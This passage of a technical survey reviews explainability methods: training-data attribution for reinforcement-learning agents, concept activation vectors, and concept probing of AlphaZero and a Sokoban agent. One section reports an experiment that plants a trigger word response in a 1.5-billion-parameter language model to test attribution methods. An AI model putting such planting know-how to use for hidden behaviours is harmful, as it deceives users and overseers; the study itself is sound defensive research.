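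For a target f, the score of record zᵢ is a version of TracIn:

Iᵢ = Σⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇L(θⱼ, zᵢ)

The sum covers the training steps that use the record, and L is the objective that PPO maximizes. A positive score means that training on the record increased the target.

The most harmful records for the return target had wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a small grid without falling into holes, some of these estimates rated a move away from the goal as better than average, or a move towards it as worse. The researchers computed more reliable advantages by averaging over many games and found that many of the harmful records had estimates with the wrong sign and large errors.

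This finding may not be the full explanation in other tasks. In FrozenLake, discarding records with wrong-signed advantages worked about as well as using influence scores, but in MiniGrid, a larger navigation task, it made training worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that their reference advantages were too noisy in MiniGrid, or that influence scores also detect other faults.

They used the action target to follow how an agent in a driving simulation learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were ones where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came mainly from times when the agent was following a car closely. Once the agent had learned this behaviour, most scores were near zero and showed no clear pattern.

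Hu and colleagues also used the scores to improve training by removing some of the records with negative influence on return in each round. Across six tasks, the agent needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training, while removing records at random made training worse. When they trained a language model to produce less toxic text, filtering cut the total running time to about a quarter. They chose the share of records to remove for each of the six tasks after trying several values, so these gains may be slightly overstated.

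The gains show that the scores separate helpful from harmful records reasonably well in bulk, but not what the agent would have done without a particular record. The paper acknowledges that its scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. The return target also relies on the advantage estimates it is meant to check. In one round of the driving task, ordinary training reduced the agent's performance, and filtering reduced it further.

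### Effects that last beyond one round

A record can look harmful in one round but prove helpful later. *RL-IF* gives examples from a spacecraft-landing task, where some records that steadied the craft had negative scores over one round but positive scores over several.

To measure such effects, RL-IF follows the change Δ in the parameters that results from removing one record. At each training step in a later round,

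new Δ = A × (previous Δ) + B × (Δ at the start of the round)

Matrix A carries the change through an ordinary training step, as in the formula Deng and colleagues studied for fixed data. Matrix B estimates the effect of collecting new data, since a different policy at the start of the round would gather different data.

The researchers tested this by removing groups of records, retraining over two rounds with newly collected data, and comparing the results with the predictions. The table shows the rank correlations for two simulated walking robots.

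| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without B | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with B | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF beat TracIn, but correlations of about 0.2 are still low. The matrix B made almost no difference, and the paper concludes that fresh collection usually matters less than the direct effect on later training steps. We think this is premature because, in practice, B accounts for how an altered policy would choose actions in the recorded states, but not for how it would reach different states. Reaching different states is the main reason to expect fresh collection to matter in a game like Breakout. Two rounds also give a small change little time to grow.

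A filtering method based on these scores runs up to five rounds of training, removes the most harmful records, then goes back and trains again on the rest. It needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance, and fewer than Hu and colleagues' filter on all six tasks. But training twice takes time, and the method was slower than ordinary PPO on two of the tasks.

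### Replaying a driving agent's accidents

Replay can be exact for a very simple agent. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated car that stores its action values in a table instead of a neural network. They logged every update to the table, so they could repeat the training with chosen updates left out.

They focused on "bad experiences", such as collisions, leaving the road or driving too close to a pedestrian. One replay skipped the updates from these experiences. Another kept the updates but removed the penalty, to separate what the agent learned from the event itself and what it learned from the penalty. The table shows how often the car reached its goal from 40 starting positions.

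| Training stage | All updates | Bad experiences skipped | Penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop of road | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In three other stages, the replays made almost no difference. Removing only the penalties was often worse than skipping the experiences, probably because the agent still learned from the reward for moving forward.

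Part of the large drop on the full task may come from the loss of training. Bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in that stage, and Irfan and colleagues did not test the effect of skipping the same number of ordinary updates.

Their explanations of single decisions are more specific. In one case, the trained car chose to brake and steer left instead of accelerating straight ahead. In episode 435 of its training, accelerating straight ahead in the same state had taken it off the road.

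| Replay | Value of braking left minus value of going straight |
|---|---|
| All updates | 6.14 |
| Without the penalty in episode 435 | 0.48 |
| Without that experience | −1.49 |

Without the experience, the car would have gone straight. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of the 7.63 change. The researchers examined 47 decisions in this way, each shortly before one of the altered policies failed. In 46 of them, removing a small group of bad experiences, or only their penalties, made the trained agent choose the failing policy's action. The median group contained one experience.

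This clearly answers "why left and not straight?", but it relies on replay. An agent that had not had the accident in episode 435 might have gone straight there later, run off the road and learned the same lesson, so replay may overstate the accident's effect. Many of the agent's choices were also close to ties, which makes them easy to reverse.

### A planted behaviour in a language model

Attribution in a large network is easier to check when the right answer is known in advance. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and released the test as BehaviorTrace. The model learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A few supervised examples introduced this response. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps, a randomly chosen half of the model's responses could earn a bonus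 for containing "QZXBT". An attribution method should identify the responses that received the bonus.

These responses seem to have caused the behaviour. In a similar earlier experiment, retraining without them lowered the rate of "QZXBT" answers by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

The table shows the share of each method's top-ranked responses that had received the bonus, for three training runs with different random seeds. GAS is a version of TracIn that ignores the size of the gradients.

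| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, matched or beat the other methods on two of the three seeds, although all of the methods seemed to do well. This happened because the training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt, and the gradient is zero if they all earn the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ, so steps with bonuses tended to have large gradients. When Nautiyal looked only at early steps with non-zero gradients, every method was close to chance, which was unavoidable because this test gave all responses in a step the same score.

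A second test scored each response separately, using new responses from a partly trained model. A score of 0.5 is chance level. Nautiyal adjusted for the probability the model assigned to each response, because that probability alone predicted the behaviour at least as well as the gradient methods did.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction (GAS) | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
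| Gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

A researcher who ran only seed 0 would conclude that direction carries no information, but seed 1 suggests that it does. Even generating new responses from the same seed 1 model lowered the score for direction from 0.624 to 0.526.

Looking at single words was more promising. On all three seeds, the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens pointed in a similar direction to a target built from real responses containing the word. In a whole response, the gradients of many other words may outweigh it.

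The experiment covers one small model and one planted word, which a simple text search would find. It also doesn't refute Hu and colleagues, whose approach scored zero in the first test because it uses only recent records and the bonuses came early in training. But the experiment gives good reason to distrust any agent attribution result that comes from one training run and has no comparison with gradient size.

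### Clips that summarise behaviour

Some methods show people an agent's trajectories without tracing their influence. The best known is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018. *TREX* (2026) discusses it alongside Deshmukh and colleagues' method as a trajectory-based explanation, but the two methods serve different purposes. HIGHLIGHTS selects clips of an agent playing after its training has ended, so the clips illustrate the agent's behaviour but cannot have caused it.

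HIGHLIGHTS chooses states where a wrong action would be costly. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its measure of importance as the gap between the best and worst action values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

In Pong, this picks out a moment when moving down would lose the ball, but not one when the ball is about to get past the opponent. As the agent plays, the algorithm keeps a summary of a fixed number of important states, along with the moves just before and after each one. A new state replaces the least important one if its gap is larger.

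Such a summary can show similar situations repeatedly. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, so that it can include less important but different situations. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects clips by other criteria, such as how often the agent visits a state.

The importance measure uses the agent's own value estimates, so a summary can leave out a dangerous state if the agent doesn't recognise the danger. *I Don't Think So* (2021) also points out that two agents may agree about which states are important and act alike in them, for example when reaching a goal or escaping a threat, even though one is much better overall. Their summaries could then look almost the same.

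## Concepts as directions in a network's activations: TCAV and its successors

A heat map can highlight a zebra's flank without showing whether the network responded to the stripes, the colours or the outline. Concept methods examine the network's activations to distinguish these possibilities. They usually assume that a layer represents a concept such as "striped" as a direction, so that images with stripes produce activations further along that direction than images without them.

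Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known of these methods, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", it takes six steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs. For some concepts, 30 examples are enough.
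2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations f(x) of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, is the concept activation vector (CAV), v.
4. For each zebra photograph x, compute how fast the zebra score h would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of v: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
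5. Report the TCAV score, which is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.
6. Repeat the process with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The last step is needed because a classifier trained on any two sets of images gives a vector, even if both sets are random. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly different test, which compares a concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on random images.

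TCAV doesn't require retraining the network, and it can test concepts that aren't among the network's own labels. Kim and colleagues found that one classifier's score for "fire engine" was sensitive to red, and its score for "apron" to a "female" concept. They also studied a network that graded diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases as moderate. Using TCAV, they found that the network's score for "mild" was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of moderate cases, which gave a doctor a specific fault to correct.

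### What counting signs leaves out

Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, the class score is 2h₁ − h₂², and the CAV is (0, 1). The gradient of the score is (2, −2h₂), so the sensitivity S is −2h₂. These are the sensitivities for five images of the class:

| h₂ | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −6 |

Two of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.4. This looks close to neutral, although the class score responds strongly to the concept on every image. The TCAV score would still be 0.4 if the last sensitivity were −600. If the class score were 2h₁ + 0.001h₂ instead, the concept would get the maximum TCAV score of 1. A concept with the CAV (1, 0) would also get 1, although its effect is 2,000 times larger.

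Counting signs also makes the score unstable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that adding random examples reduces the variance of TCAV scores at first, but that the variance then often levels off. This is probably because some images have sensitivities so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV can flip their signs.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) replace each vote of 0 or 1 with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the vote changes near zero. With α = 1, a change in sensitivity from 0.01 to −0.01 moves the vote from 0.504 to 0.496, instead of from 1 to 0. Large effects still look alike, since sensitivities of 6 and 600 both give a vote of about 1. They also show, assuming normally distributed CAVs, that one CAV trained on all the examples can match the average result of many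 CAVs trained on parts of them, with no more variance.

### Decoded, sensitive or used

The claim that a network "has" a concept can mean three things, and each needs a different experiment.

| Claim | Experiment that supports it |
|---|---|
| The concept can be decoded from a layer | Train a linear probe on the layer's activations and test it on new examples |
| The output is sensitive to the concept | Measure how the output changes along the CAV, as TCAV does |
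| The network uses the concept | Remove or change the concept, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes |

A class score can be sensitive to a concept that plays no part in the predictions, just as a policy can represent the colour of the bricks without acting on it. Suppose the score is 2h₁ + h₂, where h₂ is 1 for striped images and 0 for all others. The TCAV score for stripes is 1 even if no image of the class has stripes.

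Probes are most useful for finding where in a network a concept can be decoded. Kim and colleagues could decode colours well from every layer, but objects better from later ones. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) investigated which training images a small image classifier had learned the concept "snake" from. They used TRAK to find the 10,000 images that most influenced a probe's predictions, then retrained the classifier without them. A new probe was just as accurate, so the network probably learned the concept from a broad range of images.

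However, a probe's accuracy also depends on the images used to test it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images that never showed the rim of a microscope lens. They then audited it with images in which they had added the rim to some melanomas. As the correlation between rim and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the share of importance the probe assigned to the rim rose to as much as 12%. The network did not change, so the increase came entirely from the auditing images.

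Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether a network uses a concept. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, which were wrong more often for some networks than for others. They then removed the captions. A network that still classified the pictures accurately must have been using the picture. TCAV scores for the picture and caption concepts closely followed these results. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

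This is good evidence that sensitivity to a concept can track the network's use of it, at least when an experimenter can cleanly separate the concepts, which is harder with stripes and zebras.

### Finding concepts without labels

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method meant to find concepts automatically. ACE cuts photographs of one class into segments of several sizes, runs each segment through the network and groups segments with similar activations. TCAV then scores each group as a candidate concept.

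For the class "basketball", the top concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. To test whether the network used the concepts it was found to rank highly, they removed the top five from images, and the network then misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

People could easily see what the segments in a group had in common, and picked out a segment that didn't belong 99% of the time. Naming the groups was harder, and on average only 56% of participants chose a group's most common name or a synonym.

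ACE puts each segment in exactly one group. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, allow an image to contain several concepts. They collect the activations for many image crops in a matrix A, with one row per crop, and approximate it by a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept's direction, and U contains the amount of each concept in each crop. To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1 and calculates the share of the resulting output variance that involves each concept, called the total Sobol index. For an image with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2 and the class score 2h₁ − h₂², the index is 0.19 for the first activation and 0.81 for the second. Unlike a TCAV score, the index reflects the size of an effect, but it does not show that the second activation lowers the class score.

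When Fel and colleagues removed concepts from the activations in order of importance, the class score fell faster with this ranking than with TCAV's. They also tested whether explanations helped people predict a network's answers on new images. The table gives accuracy relative to that of people who saw no explanations.

| Task | CRAFT | Best heat map | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 1.53 | 1.34 | 1.15 |
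| Identifying leaves | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The foxes were chosen as a difficult case, and there both concept methods left people worse off than no explanation.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) shows that clustering and matrix factorisation are both forms of dictionary learning, which approximates activations as combinations of a set of directions. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the methods differ only in their constraints. Clustering allows one direction per example, CRAFT allows several in non-negative amounts, and a sparse autoencoder keeps most amounts at zero. None of these constraints guarantees that a direction matches a concept people have a name for.

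Network dissection labels single units instead of directions. It compares the image regions where a unit is most active with regions that people have labelled, and gives the unit the label whose regions overlap best. The results depend heavily on which labelled images are used. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) labelled 123 units of a scene classifier twice, using a different image collection each time, and 60 of them got very different labels. One unit was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

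### Does the vector point at the concept?

Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same problem with CAVs. For each of 32 concepts, they computed one CAV from each of the two collections and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was only about 0.08, although the vectors from both collections detected their concepts well.

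A CAV can detect a concept accurately and still give a misleading TCAV score. For example, suppose the activations are (1, 1) for images with a concept and (0, 0) for images without it. The perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate the two groups perfectly. But if the class score is 2h₁, where h₁ is the first activation, its sensitivity is 2 along the first vector and 0 along the second.

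Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing concept images that resemble the network's training data. They also question some of the concepts used in explanations. For example, one explanation of the class "bathroom" used "toilet" and "shower", but these were harder to learn from a network's activations than "bathroom" was, so it is doubtful that the network first recognises a toilet and then infers a bathroom.

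**Classifier normals.** Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, identified another reason why CAVs can point the wrong way. A linear classifier looks for the direction that best separates two groups, which may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose a concept raises h₁ by 1, while unrelated variation n affects both activations equally:

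- without the concept, the activations are (n, n)
- with the concept, they are (1 + n, n)

The concept's true direction is (1, 0), but a classifier will tend towards the vector (1, −1), because h₁ − h₂ cancels n and so separates the groups perfectly. A class score of h₁ + 2h₂ rises along the true direction but falls along the classifier's vector, so TCAV would report the wrong sign.

To fix this, they subtract the average activations of the examples without the concept from the average of those with it. In the example above, this gives (1, 0) if n has the same average in both groups. In tests with known concept directions, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifiers' directions were at every layer, though classifiers were better at detecting whether a concept was present. *ConEx* (2026) uses the difference of averages to build its CAVs.

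Pahde and colleagues also trained networks to recognise artificial birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the wings. With the new vectors, two of three networks got the most extreme TCAV scores possible for these parts, while classifier-based CAVs understated their importance. All the methods did equally well on the third network. (The measure was the distance from 0.5, so a score of 0 counted as much as a score of 1, although a class's defining part should raise its score.)

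**Entangled concepts.** Subtracting averages does not help when two concepts tend to occur together, because the difference then includes both. Nicolson and colleagues generated images of simple shapes in which only triangles could be red, and trained a network to recognise several classes, including "striped triangle". Red should have been irrelevant to that class, but it got a high TCAV score. It did not get a high score in images where colour and shape were independent.

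Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score was misleading, because the network classified every striped triangle correctly and so probably did not use red. We are less sure, because everything red in these images was a triangle, and the network could have used red as additional evidence without making a mistake. Recolouring the triangles and measuring the change in the class score would have tested this more directly.

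TCAV scores can also depend on the chosen layer. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for "solid red square" at one layer and lower it at the next, although probes could decode shapes from both layers with over 93% accuracy. In an ImageNet classifier, layers disagreed completely for 2% of the concept-class pairs tested, and 14% showed a fair amount of disagreement.

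Vectors for the same concept in different layers can have different effects without any of them being wrong. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two such vectors can have exactly the same effect only if the computation between their layers has a special form, which real networks are unlikely to have. They suggest that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing several layers.

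*E-TCAV* (2026) instead proposes the penultimate layer as a faster-to-compute substitute for the other layers. The drawback is that if only a linear layer follows, as in many classifiers, the gradient of the class score is the same for every image. The derivative along a CAV then has the same sign for every image, so a single CAV can only score 0 or 1.

Nicolson and colleagues see these properties as reasons to check CAVs rather than abandon them. They recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts to find unexpected similarities. Some of the properties are also useful. For example, researchers can use a CAV trained on images with stripes only on the left to test whether a network's response to stripes depends on their position. Such a test might suit an agent that has to tell a ball on the left from one on the right.

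### Auditing, erasing and replacing internal concepts

Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, is designed to avoid false alarms by considering all the concepts together. It divides the variance of a layer's activations among the listed concepts, the outcome and an unexplained remainder. When several concepts could explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the strongest. If the remainder is large, the list may be missing something important.

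In the skin-cancer test, ICON gave the microscope rim less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers of the network trained on images without it. Across other networks trained on images with the rim, its share of the final score rose to 43% as the rim became more common among melanomas. CAVs were less reliable. In a similar test with a timestamp absent from all the training images, CAVs based on Pahde and colleagues' method still gave the timestamp about 9%.

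A concept can explain variance in one layer without the network using it, since it may have no effect on later layers. ICON partly addresses this by following a concept from layer to layer. Both kinds of network represented the rim in their early layers. The share of variance it explained persisted to the output of a network that had learned the shortcut, but disappeared in the later layers of one that had not. ICON still needs someone to label the concepts, and it can miss concepts that a layer represents in a strongly non-linear way.

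In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) instead audit the link between the image and the concept scores. They alter regions of retinal photographs and check whether the scores for concepts such as "blood vessel" change as expected. Reliability varied between concepts and between the two systems they used to produce the scores. This kind of audit can show that a concept score responds to the right part of the image, but not that a diagnosis depends on that score.

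Erasing concepts from the activations tests use more directly. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, point out that sensitivity does not show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a prediction. They look for two kinds of minimal set:

- An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the other concepts are erased.
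- A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

A set is "smallest" here if no concept can be left out of it. Suppose a network answers "ship" if it detects either a harbour or open sea, and an image contains both. As with occlusion, removing either one alone does not change the answer. The abductive explanations are {harbour} and {sea}, and the contrastive explanation is {harbour, sea}.

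The number of runs needed to check every combination grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Canizales and colleagues reduce each check to a single run by assuming that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction to a different one. They get their concept vectors from captions instead of labelled images, using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. A few short explanations covered most of the images they studied.

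The results depend on the quality of the erasure. Ideally, erasing "harbour" would leave the strengths of all other concepts unchanged, but Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that real procedures may change those strengths too. If the vectors for "harbour" and "sea" are entangled, erasing one may remove part of the other.

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, avoid internal concepts altogether. Their method, DictXAI, has three steps:

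1. Write the input as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary, such as edges at different angles or typical waveforms in a heart recording.
2. Add whatever the patterns fail to reproduce as one extra pattern, so that the sum equals the original input and the network's output is unchanged.
3. Use occlusion, Integrated Gradients or LRP to divide the output among the patterns instead of the pixels.

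DictXAI users don't have to choose a layer, and they can use the same dictionary for different networks. Because DictXAI credits parts of the input, we would class it as feature attribution with more meaningful features, so it has the problems of the attribution method it uses. It also works better for concepts like an edge or a heartbeat, which can be one term in a sum, than for concepts like "harbour", since it is hard to see how to write that as a fixed pattern of pixels.

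## Concepts inside chess and puzzle-solving agents

An image classifier learns from labels that people chose, so finding human concepts in its activations is not very surprising. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether AlphaZero's network had nonetheless learned to represent positions in terms that a chess player would recognise.

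AlphaZero combines a network with a tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses the network to explore possible lines of play before choosing a move. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, which has 20 blocks of layers with 16,384 activations each.

### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" defines a concept as any function that gives a number for a position, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the paper's concepts come from the chess program Stockfish 8, whose code scores things like king safety and mobility. Another 116 were written for the paper.

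For each concept, block and saved stage of training, they fitted a linear probe to about 100,000 positions from human games. For concepts with a range of values, the probe's weights w minimise

average of [w · z − c]² + λ Σ|wᵢ|

where z is the list of activations. The penalty λ pushes most weights to zero, so the probe relies on few activations and has little room to work out the concept for itself. The score, r², comes from 30,000 other positions. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

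Three controls help to interpret the scores:

- A probe on the raw board shows which concepts can be read without a network.
- A probe on an untrained network shows how much comes from simply spreading the board over more numbers.
- A probe trained on random labels shows whether probes can score well on anything. These scored zero everywhere.

The input already contains all the information about a position, so a network cannot add any. Training increases the amount that a weighted sum of its activations can extract.

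For many concepts, scores stayed low for roughly the first 32,000 of a million training steps. From then on, they rose with depth over about the first ten blocks and then levelled off. The 2021 preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall evaluation after ten blocks, from step 64,000 onwards. Scores for "the opponent threatens mate in one" kept rising through the whole network, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead without the search.

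Other concepts were easiest to read in an early block and harder to read in later ones. McGrath and colleagues think the network either uses these concepts in a later calculation and then discards them, or stores them in a form that a linear probe can't read. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a chess-playing transformer, where accuracy fell from as much as 85% in early layers to 50–65% in deeper ones. They say the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations", but the decline could also mean that those layers no longer need the concepts.

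McGrath and colleagues also examined the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall evaluation. In all 12 cases where the probe rated White's position too highly, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the capture.

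### Why a readable concept may not be a used one

McGrath and colleagues connected concepts with the network's output by predicting its estimate of the game's result from a weighted sum of concepts. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He similarly concluded that the version at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 because it understood material, and that the version at 64,000 steps was better at king safety.

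This agreement is encouraging, but the weighted sum is a surrogate for the network, and its weights are correlations. A probe may also detect something that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself. The obvious test is to change the concept and watch the output, but the preprint explains why this is difficult in chess. If a queen is pinned in front of its king, moving it to safety exposes the king to check, so "the queen can be captured" cannot change alone. Editing the activations avoids that problem, but it may put the network in a state it never normally reaches and make its output meaningless. (The preprint mentions a study of the board game Hex that examined the use of concepts as well as their representation.)

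Even a complete list of readable concepts might not be enough to predict AlphaZero's moves. Concepts developed in much the same way in a second network trained from a different random start. But in one well-known opening position, where experts consider two replies about equally good, two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

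In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas learned late in training.

In each position, AlphaZero's search gives a best line of play and several worse ones. If the best line is best because it increases some concept, the activations along it should lie further in that concept's direction. Let z⁺ₜ be a layer's activations after t moves of the best line, and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a worse line. The method finds the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values, Σ|vᵢ|, for which

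v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

For a plan that works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros would satisfy these conditions as written, so the method presumably requires the left side to be larger by some margin.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations, and subtracting their values in the worse line from those in the best line gives (2, 1) after the first move and (−1, 1) after the second. With a margin of 1, the smallest vector is (0, 1). The first activation has a weight of 0 because it is higher in the best line after one move and lower after the other. The second has a weight of 1 because it is higher after both.

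This produces many vectors, and some describe known ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters:

1. **Teachability.** They found other positions that satisfy the same inequalities and used them as lessons for an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of them. They then tested this student on further positions for the same concept. A useful concept should help more than lessons from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
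2. **Novelty.** They recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, and extracted the main directions of variation from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector better than the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

The teachability filter is strong because it requires the concept to improve the student's play in positions the student has not seen, but it does not test whether AlphaZero relies on the vector when it chooses a move. The novelty filter is weaker evidence about what people understand. It shows that a pattern is less typical of positions from human games, but a grandmaster might fully understand an idea and rarely get the chance to play it.

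### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster attempted puzzles covering three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

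| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

(The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 but not 7 of 15.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

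All four improved, but the sample is tiny, and the paper calls the result a proof of concept. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the changes are whole numbers of puzzles that add up to 11, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but with only four puzzles per concept before and after, differences in puzzle difficulty could have a large effect on the results.

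A larger problem is that the paper describes no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. The researchers made this comparison for the student network, which improved much less when taught from random positions. Without such a group, the experiment shows that grandmasters can learn something from AlphaZero's solutions, but not that they learned these particular concepts.

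### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Programs that plan usually do it with a world model, which predicts what each action would lead to. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of chess for this. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent without an explicit world model had learned to plan.

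The agent uses a design called DRC. It has three layers with memory and runs them for three "ticks" before each move. The memory in each layer is a grid the same shape as the board, with 32 activations for each of the 64 squares. Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents solve more levels when given extra time before their first move, which suggests that they plan, though it could have another cause.

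Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them affect its actions. They proposed that this agent might build its plans from two concepts, which apply to each square separately:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

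Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after the episode ended.

They trained linear probes to predict these values. A 1×1 probe receives only the 32 activations at the square in question and has 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a route itself. A baseline probe receives the raw contents of the same square. Because most squares have the value "never", the researchers scored the probes by macro F1, which weights all five values equally. A probe that always predicted "never" could score at most 0.2.

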